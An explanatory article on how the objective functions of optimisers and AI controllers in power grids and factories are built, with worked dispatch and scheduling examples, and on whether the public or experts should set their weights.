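# Setting the goals of AI systems that run power grids and factories by public deliberation

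## From a public goal to a machine's decision

Power grids, waterworks and many factories run partly on software that searches for the operating plan that scores best on a formula. Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over more of that work, but someone still has to write the formula. In public deliberation, the people who live with the results, or a sample of them who have studied the question, say what the formula should aim for. This can apply to privately owned infrastructure too, because a company that owns the only power lines into a town is also answerable in some way to the people it serves.

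After a storm brings down power lines across a town, a utility with fewer repair crews than faults might use software to propose the order of repairs. This raises the questions of which streets should be reconnected first and who decides.

In a 2025 opinion piece for the trade outlet Utility Dive, Brandon Owens, founder of the platform AIxEnergy, imagines an AI model that decides the order in which power is restored and is trained only to maximise economic productivity. Such a model might put large warehouses ahead of nursing homes because doing so scores better on productivity. He calls this danger "optimization without deliberation". He also claims that cases like this are already starting to appear in grid operations, but he names no utility or documented incident, so the piece is stronger evidence of his concern than of what utilities are doing.

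### The parts of an optimiser

An optimiser is software that searches for the decisions that score best on a given formula within given limits. The decisions are whatever the software may choose, here the order in which a crew visits streets. The formula is the objective function. It usually adds up several aims, and a weight on each says how much that aim counts against the others. Constraints are limits that the decisions must respect whatever the score. Input data describe the situation: which lines are down, how long each repair will take, who lives where. In general form:

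Choose *x* to minimise *w*₁·*c*₁(*x*, *d*) + *w*₂·*c*₂(*x*, *d*) + … + *w*ₙ·*c*ₙ(*x*, *d*)

subject to *g*ⱼ(*x*, *d*) ≤ *b*ⱼ for every limit *j*

Here *x* stands for the decisions and *d* for the input data. Each *c* is a quantity that is better when lower, such as money lost, hours without power or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each *w* is its weight. Each *g* is a quantity that must not exceed its limit *b*.

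An invented example shows how the weights can change a decision. One crew has two streets to repair. The warehouse street takes two hours to fix, has 5 residents and loses €10,000 for every hour without power. The nursing-home street takes three hours, has 120 residents and loses €2,000 an hour. Whichever street is repaired second is without power for five hours. If the crew starts with the warehouses, the town loses €30,000 and 610 person-hours of electricity. If it starts with the nursing home, the town loses €56,000 and 385 person-hours. An optimiser would start with the warehouses if it counted only money, and with the nursing home if it counted only person-hours. To count both, it needs a price for each hour that one person spends without power. The nursing home comes first if that price is above about €116, but electrical engineering can't determine what the price should be.

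The utility could also add a constraint, such as a rule that the nursing home must have power again before its four-hour backup battery runs out. Starting with the warehouses would break this rule, so the nursing home would come first whatever the price per person-hour.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft who studies how to build moral values into products and systems, lists four ways to handle conflicting values in *Design for values* (2024). Designers can put the values on a common scale and optimise, which is what weights do. They can set a threshold that each value has to meet, which is what constraints do. They can also specify one of the values differently so that the conflict goes away, or invent a design in which it never arises. A portable generator parked outside the nursing home would be such an invention, but an optimiser can select it only if somebody has listed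 it among the possible decisions.

### Controllers that learn

Engineers train some newer systems beforehand, so the systems don't have to search through plans each time they act. The training is often reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At each step the program receives readings from the plant or grid, issues a command and receives a reward. Training adjusts the program's internal parameters so that commands that lead to a higher total reward become more likely. The total usually counts later rewards for less than early ones: *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Most of the training happens in a simulator because early attempts are bad. The result is a learned controller, a control system whose behaviour comes from data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules.

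The reward does the same job as the objective function, but during training, which usually makes priorities slower to change. A utility with a conventional optimiser can raise the price of a person-hour from €100 to €130 and get a different repair order the same afternoon. With a learned controller, the same change usually requires another round of training and testing, and there may be no single place in the finished program where an inspector could find the price used in training. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are harder to control than traditional combinations of equipment, people and rules, and more prone to unintended consequences, because they learn and evolve. The argument applies most strongly to systems that keep learning in use. If engineers freeze a controller's parameters after testing, it remains the program they tested, though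 the grid around it may change.

### The chain from judgement to outcome

What a public wants goes through several translations before it affects what happens on a street. A public judgement first becomes a stated goal, in which a public body or a deliberating public says what the infrastructure is for. The goal then needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody measures directly. The proxy goes into an objective function, the software produces an action, and the action has an outcome.

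| Link | In the power cut | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public judgement to stated goal | Residents want frail people to come first; the utility's policy says "critical customers first" | The wording covers more or less than people meant, or the wrong people took part |
| Stated goal to proxy | "Critical" becomes an entry on a register of medical addresses | Frail people who never registered do not count |
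| Proxy to objective function | A registered address gets extra weight | The weight is too small to change any decision, or another term cancels it |
| Objective function to action | The software proposes a route for the crew | Repair times are wrong, the search stops at a poor plan, or training has produced a different habit from the one intended |
| Action to outcome | The crew drives out and reconnects the street | A fallen tree blocks the road, or residents respond in a way nobody modelled |

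The first link is difficult even where everybody seems to agree. Irene Niet, who wrote her dissertation at Eindhoven University of Technology on AI in the electricity system, has studied it in the Netherlands. *Public Values in Power*, which she presented at an energy conference in 2022, draws on interviews with organisations across the Dutch electricity system and on documents that some of them had published. Several organisations named the same values as priorities: sustainability, reliability, affordability, equity and equality, and balances of power. These values came from people in the sector, not from a survey of households, and the paper warns against dropping a value merely because the interviewees did not mention it.

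A list like that still leaves room for disagreement. According to *Responsible use of AI in the electricity market*, a January 2025 article about the dissertation in the university magazine Cursor, Niet found that hardly anyone calls a value unimportant. But organisations disagree about which value should take priority when resources are scarce, and they narrow or widen a value's meaning to suit themselves. Sustainability can mean only cutting carbon dioxide emissions, or it can also include social conditions. The narrow meaning hides social problems, while the broad one combines several competing aims. Niet also observes that an organisation can meet the formal requirements for a value without protecting it.

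Van de Poel describes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms for a particular context below them, and design requirements at the bottom. One value can lead to different requirements depending on how designers understand it. In a health app, privacy understood as secrecy means collecting as little data as possible, while privacy understood as control means asking users what they want to share and recording their answers. If privacy means that data may go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, designers need norms of that kind before they can build anything. Designers can also work up the hierarchy, starting from a requirement and asking what it is for. This seems more useful for infrastructure, where the software often exists long before anyone thinks of consulting the public about it.

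A proxy can mislead even when every figure in the data is correct. Owens gives the example of demand forecasts built on past consumption, which treat past use as a measure of need. If a poor neighbourhood used little electricity because it had limited access, the forecast shows low demand there, the utility invests little, and access stays limited.

This problem may affect some of Niet's values more than others. In *Societal impacts of AI integration in the EU electricity market*, Niet, Van den Berghe and van Est (2023) concluded that AI could improve sustainability, reliability and affordability in the Dutch market, since faster and more accurate systems can absorb more wind and solar power. They found the effects on equity and on balances of power uncertain, because AI takes over some of participants' tasks but its complexity excludes those with fewer resources. A further reason, which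 is an inference and not their finding, may be that values with accepted units are much easier to include in the objective function. The first three values have familiar units (tonnes of carbon dioxide, minutes of interruption, euros), while the other two have none that everyone accepts.

Once the system is running, people respond to what it does. Van de Poel mentions the rebound effect, in which people use an energy-saving product more because it is cheaper to run, and the saving shrinks or disappears. The public's judgement can also change. Members of a neighbourhood energy cooperative might agree that electric cars charge in order of arrival, then two years later, with that rule already in the software, prefer that doctors on call go first. Checking the whole chain is also difficult because, according to Van de Poel, there are no good methods yet for establishing that a design embodies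 the values its makers intended.

### Four degrees of autonomy

The harm an error does depends partly on how independently the system acts. It may only forecast, advise a person who then chooses, act while a person watches and can step in, or act alone.

*Governing AI in Electricity Systems* (Niet, van Est and Veraart, 2021) gives examples of grid software with varying degrees of human involvement. Forecasting software predicts demand for the coming hours and, over longer periods, where the network will become too small. Other software shows operators precisely which local home batteries and electric cars could charge or discharge on request, and the operators decide what to do. AI can also balance supply and demand with no human involvement, and small experiments on micro-grids were already doing this in 2021. Even forecasting has political consequences if operators build where it predicts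 growth, because it then helps determine which districts get new cables.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify the same decisions by the human's role. A person may have no routine part in the decision, may supervise and override, may have to approve each action before it happens, or may set the goals and limits within which the machine works. They assign tasks to these modes according to how serious the consequences are and how quickly the machine must act. The machine may balance load on its own, provided there are safeguards, because people cannot react within milliseconds. Restoring service after an outage requires human approval, because a mistake can do serious physical or social harm. They base the scheme on standards, law and crisis research, and present it as a set of ideal types without testing it.

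Under their scheme, a person would sign off the repair order in the storm-hit town. This check is useful but weaker than it sounds, because the weights have already ranked the list that the person sees. Niet and colleagues (2021) note that grid operators often buy such programs from outside firms and do not know how they work, which can lead them to trust the output too much. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a steady stream of alerts can overwhelm operators when time is short. Someone who doesn't know how much weight the program gives a person-hour isn't deciding that weight by approving the list.

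Fast automated control removes even this check. Software that issues a plan every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and operators can at least glance at each of them. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 864,000 a day, too many for anyone to review one by one. People can still set the objective, the constraints and the conditions under which control passes to a person or to a fallback controller, a simpler and well-understood one that takes over near a limit. They have to set all of these beforehand, and a badly chosen weight will affect thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern in the outcomes. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve the goal-setting role chiefly for crises, but it seems at least as necessary for fast routine control, where it is the only role left for people. Sharma and Pursiainen read the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as requiring that people be able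 to oversee high-risk systems, but not as forbidding fully automated operation.

### Who should choose the objective

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical question, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. Almost everyone accepts this division in principle, but people disagree about where to draw the line in practice when AI runs infrastructure.

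On one view, the choice of objective is political. A power network distributes something scarce, and its decisions bind everyone connected to it, even those who disagree. The owner of a solar farm told to cut its output on a sunny afternoon can reasonably ask why the neighbouring farm was not chosen instead. Replying that the software minimised cost doesn't explain why someone made cost the objective. If technical facts can't settle that choice, the people who have to live with it should have a say. This view underlies Owens's demand for rules on which values a system's objectives contain and who may update them.

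The other view is that accountable experts should set the objective. The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who opposes democratising AI, argues that people can demand democratic control over what coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation, as states do. In his view, software by itself does none of these things, and the institutions that use it are already under democratic control. Through those institutions, the public should settle coarse questions, such as standards of performance, and leave fine ones, such as what data to train a model on, to the people who understand them. He thinks the fine questions do not justify the resources that democracy requires. One could add that an engineer who sets a weight badly answers to an employer and perhaps a regulator, while a panel of citizens disbands without being held accountable. Consultation also does not guarantee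 a fair result. Van de Poel, who does not oppose participation, warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the most powerful participants and neglect marginal groups and future generations. He also holds that designers should not take the values people express at face value.

These are good reasons not to put every parameter to a vote, but how fine-grained a parameter is doesn't show whether the public should decide it. The €116 would be one entry in a configuration file, yet it determines whether 120 people wait three hours or five. The estimate of the repair time is in the same file and affects the result just as much, but a public meeting has nothing to add to it. A better test is whether evidence could settle the number. Evidence can settle the repair time, but not what an hour without power is worth compared with a warehouse's losses. Some numbers involve both kinds of question.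 For example, the crew needs a target for how long before the battery's four hours run out it should finish. Engineers can judge how reliable such batteries are, but the target also depends on how much risk to the residents the town will accept, which is not an engineering question.

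## How a power grid is dispatched and what AI does in it

A power grid's wires store almost no electricity, so production has to match consumption at every moment. Grid operators choose a day ahead which plants to run, then decide every few minutes how much each one should produce. Automatic equipment handles the seconds in between. Optimisers and simple control rules did nearly all of this work before anyone suggested using AI, so many of the choices the public might want to make are already built into the software.

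### From a day ahead to a tenth of a second

A coal plant can take many hours to start from cold, and it burns fuel before it sells any electricity. Someone therefore has to choose a day ahead which plants will run, a step engineers call unit commitment. In much of the United States, the regional grid operator does this with optimisation software that searches for the cheapest schedule that covers forecast demand with some capacity to spare. The software uses a demand forecast for each hour of the next day and each plant's start-up cost, running cost and minimum running time. Scheduling 100 plants over 24 hours involves 2,400 linked on-or-off decisions. Across most of Europe, plant owners draw up their own schedules after a day-ahead auction, and the grid operator pays some of them to change if the result would overload a line.

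By the next afternoon the forecast is always a little wrong, because, for example, clouds have arrived early or a factory has shut down. Dispatch corrects for this. In US markets, an optimiser calculates about every five minutes how much each running plant should produce next, and software sends each plant its new target. Operators watch the targets and can override them. Control rooms differ in whether someone approves each set of targets before it goes out.

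Between two dispatch runs, the grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. It should stay at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the plants' rotating machines slow down and the frequency falls. Speed controllers on the plants respond within seconds, each raising output in proportion to the drop. That stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, so a central program sends further corrections every few seconds, without human approval, until the frequency is back to normal.

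Protection relays are faster still. A relay measures current and voltage at one point, and if the readings match a fault, such as a tree touching a wire, it opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. It follows fixed settings and has no objective function. The power the line was carrying moves at once to neighbouring lines. If one of those overloads, its relay may disconnect it too, and a blackout can spread this way within minutes. To prevent this, the dispatch plan has to leave enough spare capacity on the lines in advance.

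### The dispatch formula

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of production or use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. In simplified form, the dispatch problem is:

Choose *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and *s* ≥ 0 to minimise *c*₁*p*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*p*ₙ + *V*·*s*

subject to

- *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ + *s* = *D* (production plus unserved demand equals total demand)
- *m*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ ≤ *M*ᵢ for every plant *i* (plant limits)
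- |*f*ₗ| ≤ *F*ₗ for every line *l* (line limits)
- |*f*ₗ + *L*ₗₑ·*f*ₑ| ≤ *F*ₗ for every line *l* and every other line *e* that might fail
- the unused capacity of the other plants ≥ *p*ₖ for every plant *k* that might fail

Here *p* is a plant's output and *c* is its cost per megawatt-hour. *D* is demand, and *s* is load shedding, the part of demand that the operator leaves unserved by cutting customers off. *V* is the value of lost load, the money value of one megawatt-hour that customers wanted and did not get. *f* is the flow on a line and *F* is the line's limit.

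The last two constraints require the grid to survive any single failure. *L*ₗₑ is the share of line *e*'s power that would move to line *l* if *e* failed. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) uses factors of this kind, which come from a linear approximation that ignores losses and changes in voltage. Suppose line *e* carries 60 MW and half of that would move to line *l*, which carries 50 MW and can take 70 MW. Line *l* would then carry 80 MW, above its limit, so the optimiser has to change the plan while both lines are still working.

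These constraints multiply quickly. The test grid that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used has 186 lines, which gives 34,410 pairs of a failing line and another line that has to carry the redirected power. Real grids are much larger, so operators check only a selected list of failures. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that this calculation is slow enough to limit what it can study in real time.

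### Two plants and one price

Suppose demand is 100 MW and two plants can each produce up to 80 MW. Plant A costs $30 per megawatt-hour and plant B costs $50. Leaving failures aside, the optimiser runs A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW, at a total cost of $3,400 an hour. If demand rose by one megawatt, B would have to supply it, adding $50 an hour to the cost, so the price is $50 per megawatt-hour.

That price is a shadow price, the amount by which the lowest achievable cost changes when a constraint changes by one unit. Here the constraint is that supply must equal demand. Plant A's limit has a shadow price too. If A could produce one more megawatt, it would replace one from B and save $20 an hour.

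The same two plants give quite different results if one number changes. The values of lost load in the table are invented.

| Situation | Plant A | Plant B | Unserved | Total cost per hour | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of 100 MW | 80 MW | 20 MW | 0 | $3,400 | $50 |
| The same, but A's line carries only 70 MW | 70 MW | 30 MW | 0 | $3,600 | $50 for customers |
| Demand of 170 MW, *V* = $10,000 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 10 MW | $106,400 | $10,000 |
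| Demand of 100 MW, *V* = $40 | 80 MW | 0 | 20 MW | $3,200 | $40 |

With the weaker line, customers still pay B's cost of $50, but an extra megawatt at A's end of the line is worth only $30. The $20 difference is the line's shadow price. This is why many US markets have different prices at different places on the grid.

At a demand of 170 MW, the plants together can produce only 160 MW, so 10 MW goes unserved. Running the plants costs $6,400. The other $100,000 is an estimate of the harm to the customers who lose power, and no one is billed for it. One more megawatt of demand would also go unserved, so the price should jump to the value of lost load. At that price, anyone who can do without electricity has a reason to switch off, and investors have a reason to build a plant or battery that may run for only a few hours a year. The argument is weaker for households, since most never see the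 price as it changes and so can't respond to it.

The last row sets *V* below plant B's cost, which no regulator would do. The optimiser then cuts off 20 MW of demand while B stands idle. So the value of lost load affects the price in a shortage and also determines how expensive a plant has to be before the software cuts off demand instead of running it.

Economists estimate this value by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing a region's economic output by its electricity use. The results vary widely with the kind of customer, the hour and the length of the outage, so a single *V* is an average over very different losses. Surveys can also understate the harm to poor households, which may state low figures because they have little money.

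The example also breaks the single-failure rule. If plant A failed when demand was 100 MW, plant B could supply only 80 MW, so the grid would need another 20 MW from a third plant, a battery or customers who have agreed to switch off at short notice. This backup costs money even when nothing fails.

### Choices already inside the formula

In most markets, *c* is the price the plant's owner offers, within limits set by the market's rules. This price includes the harm that smoke does to neighbours only if the law makes the owner pay for that harm. A price on carbon dioxide could therefore change which plant runs first. The payment rule is also a choice. In markets that pay every plant the same price, customers in the first row pay $5,000 for electricity that cost $3,400 to produce, and plant A keeps the $1,600 difference. That money helps pay for building cheap plants, but a regulator could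 instead pay each plant its own cost.

How secure the grid must be is also partly a political choice. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the reliability standards and a federal commission approves them. But developers can also make similar choices when they set the weights in dispatch software. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a dispatch program that relieves overloaded lines by changing the output of plants and batteries and by curtailing wind and solar power, which means telling those plants to produce less than they could. Its objective function adds up penalties rather than fuel costs. It gives priority to relieving present overloads, and breaking a limit that protects against a scheduled outage carries a smaller penalty than curtailing renewable power to respect that limit. This is reasonable for a simulated contest, but on a public grid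 it would mean accepting some risk of a later overload in exchange for cleaner electricity, and engineers alone shouldn't make that choice.

The reserve margin is the capacity that a region has beyond its expected peak demand. With a peak of 170 MW and a margin of 15%, the two-plant region would need 195.5 MW and has only 160 MW. The margin affects how often the five-minute formula has no solution without load shedding, although it is not part of the formula. By convention, many North American planners aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. Under European Union law, national authorities set a standard by comparing the value of lost load with the cost of new capacity. Suppose keeping one more megawatt available costs $60,000 a year. Adding capacity is then worthwhile until shortages fall to six hours a year if *V* is $10,000, or three hours if *V* is $20,000.

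Texas leaves more of this to prices. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) explains that the state has an energy-only market, with no separate capacity market. Plants earn most of their money by selling electricity, so high prices in scarce hours have to pay for capacity that is idle most of the year. The state's Public Utility Commission caps these prices, and lowered the cap from $9,000 to $5,000 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2022, after the pricing failure of the previous winter. A lower cap protects customers from extreme bills but weakens the incentive to build spare plants. GridLab also notes that Texas lets new plants connect before the network has room for all their output, and manages the resulting congestion through prices and by sometimes having some plants cut their output. This lets new plants connect sooner.

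Other bodies help the commission write such rules. A 2026 rule on connecting data centres and other large customers passed through two specialist subcommittees, a technical advisory committee and ERCOT's board before the commission approved it, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). ERCOT counted more than 200 hours of live discussion and workshops, with about 500 participants on average. The participants included consumer advocates as well as developers, utilities and generators with money at stake. The process was open to anyone with the time and knowledge to follow it, and a random sample of Texans might have raised different questions. Changes to ERCOT's dispatch and pricing rules go through a similar process.

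### AI that forecasts and calculates

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid operation. ERCOT uses two tools to predict how much energy the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each tool averages predictions from several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. The tools help staff analyse the market, and people decide what to do about the results.

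ERCOT is also developing a detector for faulty prices. It traced most pricing anomalies to wrong input data in the dispatch program, and its current rule-based checks have missed some for more than six months. Even a well-chosen objective gives wrong prices and wrong dispatch if the input data are wrong.

Other deployed tools are further from dispatch. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, checks applications from new plants with HyperQ, a tool it deployed with Google's Tapestry. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), PJM's chief strategy officer rules out autonomous operation of the grid for now and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators in several countries have begun to use AI to monitor lines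 and isolate faults.

Fast approximations of power-flow calculations are less mature. A conventional program finds the flows by solving a large set of equations for each scenario. A neural network trained on many solved cases can instead estimate the flows for a new case in one pass. The estimate may break the laws of physics, especially in conditions that were rare in the training data. A cautious operator would therefore use the network to pick out dangerous scenarios and run the full calculation on those.

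ERCOT lists this as a possible use, and its research programme includes learned models for such calculations, as Utility Dive has reported. Walton (December 2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working together on machine learning for interconnection planning, which determines whether and how a new plant or data centre can connect to the grid. That work concerns planning the future grid, not controlling the present one.

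Much larger claims have come with the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 projects under it, several of them on grid operation. POWER Magazine reported a speech by Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose teams have trained models on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. He said such models could run connection studies in minutes instead of months or years, with speedups of up to a thousandfold. This is a developer's claim about studies, and a model's speed doesn't show how often its answers are right. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an approach works and deserves more money.

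### Rerouting power in simulation

Operators can often relieve an overloaded line without changing any plant's output, by switching off another line or regrouping the connections inside a substation so that the power takes a different path. This is cheap, but there are many possible actions to choose from. Even a test grid with 14 substations has 405 at each step, or 203 once researchers remove duplicates, and those 203 give more than 41,000 combinations over two steps.

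RTE, the French transmission operator, made this a test for AI through its *Learning to Run a Power Network* contests. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps and fails if it causes a blackout. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes how the methods changed over the contests from 2019 to 2023. The 2019 winner combined reinforcement learning with imitation of examples. A 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, a method known from board games that simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. The 2023 winners used reinforcement learning with hand-written rules.

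Zetto and colleagues then tested an AlphaZero-style agent on the 14-substation grid, in scenarios that each last 28 days. With no intervention, the grid kept running for 10.5% of the time on average. A strong reinforcement-learning agent without look-ahead search reached 91.8%, and the best AlphaZero version reached 98.43%. That version had the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived. A reward that combined several objectives peaked at about 56%. The test favoured the survival reward because it measured success by survival. Even so, an agent given a single reward that combines several public aims may learn the most important one less well. The researchers conclude that reliable control requires rules drawn from engineering knowledge as well as reinforcement learning.

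A newer result further weakens the case for learning. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 contest with a controller that contains no learned decision rule. It uses the linear factors and an optimiser to propose actions, simulates each one over the next ten minutes, and picks the one with the best predicted result. On a grid with 118 connection points, 186 lines and 62 generators, it completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. The team had tried learned components in earlier versions. One that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, one that ranked actions only matched their hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tested.

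Part of the success came from a loophole. The contest simulates attacks that disconnect lines, but cancels an attack if one of the possible targets in that region is already out of service. The researchers therefore had the controller keep one line per region disconnected. In 764 trial runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. They disclose the trick and warn that a real attacker could choose another line and benefit from the lost spare capacity. The contest's score gives 80% of the weight to operating cost and 20% to using the available renewable power.

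The controller made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and each step lasts five minutes. A person would have more than four minutes to review most proposals, so speed is not a good reason to remove human approval from this task. Siemens Energy is leading a Genesis project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission to develop a prototype that ranks switching options by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. POWER Magazine reports that operators would review every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

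Many other recent results come from simulators. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (April 2026), for instance, measures reward, survival and decision time on grids from the same family of contests. In Germany, the utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners used data from an industrial estate to develop prototype AI controllers for local grids, but they only simulated the control, according to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*. A more basic obstacle on local grids is that operators often don't know the state of individual lines, because they have too few measuring devices.

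### Language models for operators

Language models are still further from controlling equipment, and *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the reason. A language model produces a plausible continuation of its input, but a dispatch plan has to respect every physical limit. Writing those limits into the model's instructions does not guarantee that its plan will respect them.

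Developers therefore tend to connect language models to established engineering software. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) describes agents that operate PSS®E, a Siemens program for grid studies. The agents follow written procedures that set out which inputs a study needs, in what order to call the program, which checks to run and what to do if a step fails. The language model organises the work, and PSS®E calculates the flows. The agents do not operate equipment on a live grid.

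ERCOT suggests that language models could gather sensor data during live operation and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding. It presents this only as a potential use and lists missing safeguards and a poor grasp of physical principles among the models' weaknesses. A load-shedding recommendation, like the repair list in the storm-hit town, would already include a judgement about who should get priority.

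In 2026, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services began a trial of systems that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how a grid works. They will test the systems in the laboratory's own operations centre, on problems such as where to shut off power during wildfires. According to the science news site AZoM, PNNL engineer Todd Hay says people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He wants tools that turn complex data into information a person can use to make a decision. A person has time to use such tools during a wildfire, which leaves minutes or hours to decide, but not when demand changes within tens of milliseconds.

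China's two main grid companies have announced their own language models. China Southern Power Grid presented MegaWatt in 2023, and State Grid presented Guangming in late 2024. Both companies describe uses ranging from inspecting equipment to supporting dispatch. The companies' own accounts are weak evidence of how much authority the models have in control rooms or who approves their proposals.

### Where nobody approves the action

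AI already acts without case-by-case approval on the customer side of the grid. RAND describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. Its researchers modelled their effect on a European grid during one very cold week. The building controls more than doubled the energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Moving use to other hours improved reserves and smoothed demand but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind farms saved almost nothing. RAND also warns of a hypothetical case, much like Owens's warehouses and nursing homes, in which an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's measured performance.

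On the grid itself, the micro-grid experiments that Niet and colleagues described in 2021 come closest to AI that balances supply and demand alone. The large US operators have not announced anything similar for their main grids. If they adopted such AI, testing each system separately might not be enough. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations and found that the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more grid operators had AI. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to their neighbours' unexpected moves. A person approving each action in one control room could easily miss this problem, because every action might look sensible from there.

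## How AI controls factories and who sets their targets

Factory software does two main jobs. Process control keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where engineers want them, and scheduling sets what to make, when and on which machine. Both need targets, as grid dispatch does. A regulator usually reviews a grid's dispatch rules, but a factory's owner can choose most of its targets without asking anyone outside the company.

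### What the software aims for

The most common process controller has no objective function at all. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller compares a measurement, such as the liquid level in a tank, with its target and sets a valve according to the gap:

valve position = *K*₁·(present gap) + *K*₂·(sum of past gaps) + *K*₃·(rate at which the gap is changing)

The first term corrects the present error, the second removes a small error that persists, and the third slows a change before it overshoots. Engineers choose the three *K*s. Many plants also have advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and gives the PID controllers new targets. Prices usually enter at this level. A typical objective is:

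Choose settings *x* to maximise *p*·*y*(*x*) − *c*·*h*(*x*) − *k*·*q*(*x*)

Here *y* is the amount of good product made in an hour and *p* is its price, while *h* is the energy used and *c* is its price. The amount of off-specification product, which fails the quality limits, is *q*, and it carries a penalty of *k* per tonne. Constraints keep temperatures and pressures within safe ranges.

Companies describe their own aims in similar terms. The chemical company Evonik and the AI firm Imubit (2026) are modelling the trade-offs among throughput, yield, stability and energy cost in a pilot in Singapore. Case summaries from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) describe a system by the oil company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks that converts production and energy efficiency into a single sum of money.

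An invented example shows what such a sum can leave out. A plant sells its product for €500 a tonne, pays €60 per megawatt-hour for energy and puts a €400 penalty on each tonne that fails to meet specification.

| | Gentle setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Good product per hour | 10.0 tonnes | 10.4 tonnes |
| Energy per hour | 5 MWh | 6 MWh |
| Off-specification product per hour | 0 | 0.1 tonnes |
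| Score per hour | €4,700 | €4,800 |
| Solvent vapour released per hour (not in the formula) | 10 kg | 16 kg |

The optimiser picks the hard setting, which releases 6 kg more solvent vapour into the neighbours' air every hour. It would pick the gentle setting if the formula charged more than about €17 per kilogram of vapour. A permit that allowed 20 kg an hour would not change this choice, since both settings comply. In general, constraints prevent the worst outcomes but don't reward an optimiser for doing better than the limit, so it will use the whole allowance if that increases profit.

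A scheduling objective usually counts delay and idle machines:

Choose the order of jobs to minimise *w*₁·*T*₁ + … + *w*ₙ·*T*ₙ + *c*·*S*

*T* is how many hours late each job finishes, *w* is the penalty for each of those hours, *S* is the time machines stand idle while workers clean them or change tools, and *c* is the cost of an idle hour. Even ten jobs on one machine can be run in 3,628,800 different sequences. The formula takes the speed of work as an input. If a manager enters 50 seconds per unit instead of 60, the line is scheduled to make 72 units an hour instead of 60 and fewer jobs run late, so the score improves. The score doesn't include the effect on the worker, who has a sixth less time for each unit.

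Injuries and product durability are easy to leave out of an objective because they show up late. A schedule that makes an accident slightly more likely can look better for months, and a washing machine that will fail after three years can pass the same factory test as one that will last for ten. In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call translating human intentions into a formal objective "goal encoding". They argue that this step always simplifies those intentions, and that if the objective omits something important, better optimisation only refines the wrong answer.

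### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of a learned controller running part of a working plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller.

The controller runs one distillation column, which separates butadiene from other substances by boiling point. The boiling points are close together, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The column uses waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, which costs almost nothing but varies, and steam, which is dependable but takes fuel to make. Rain or a sudden drop in air temperature can disturb the column. PID and APC had not handled these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according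 to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

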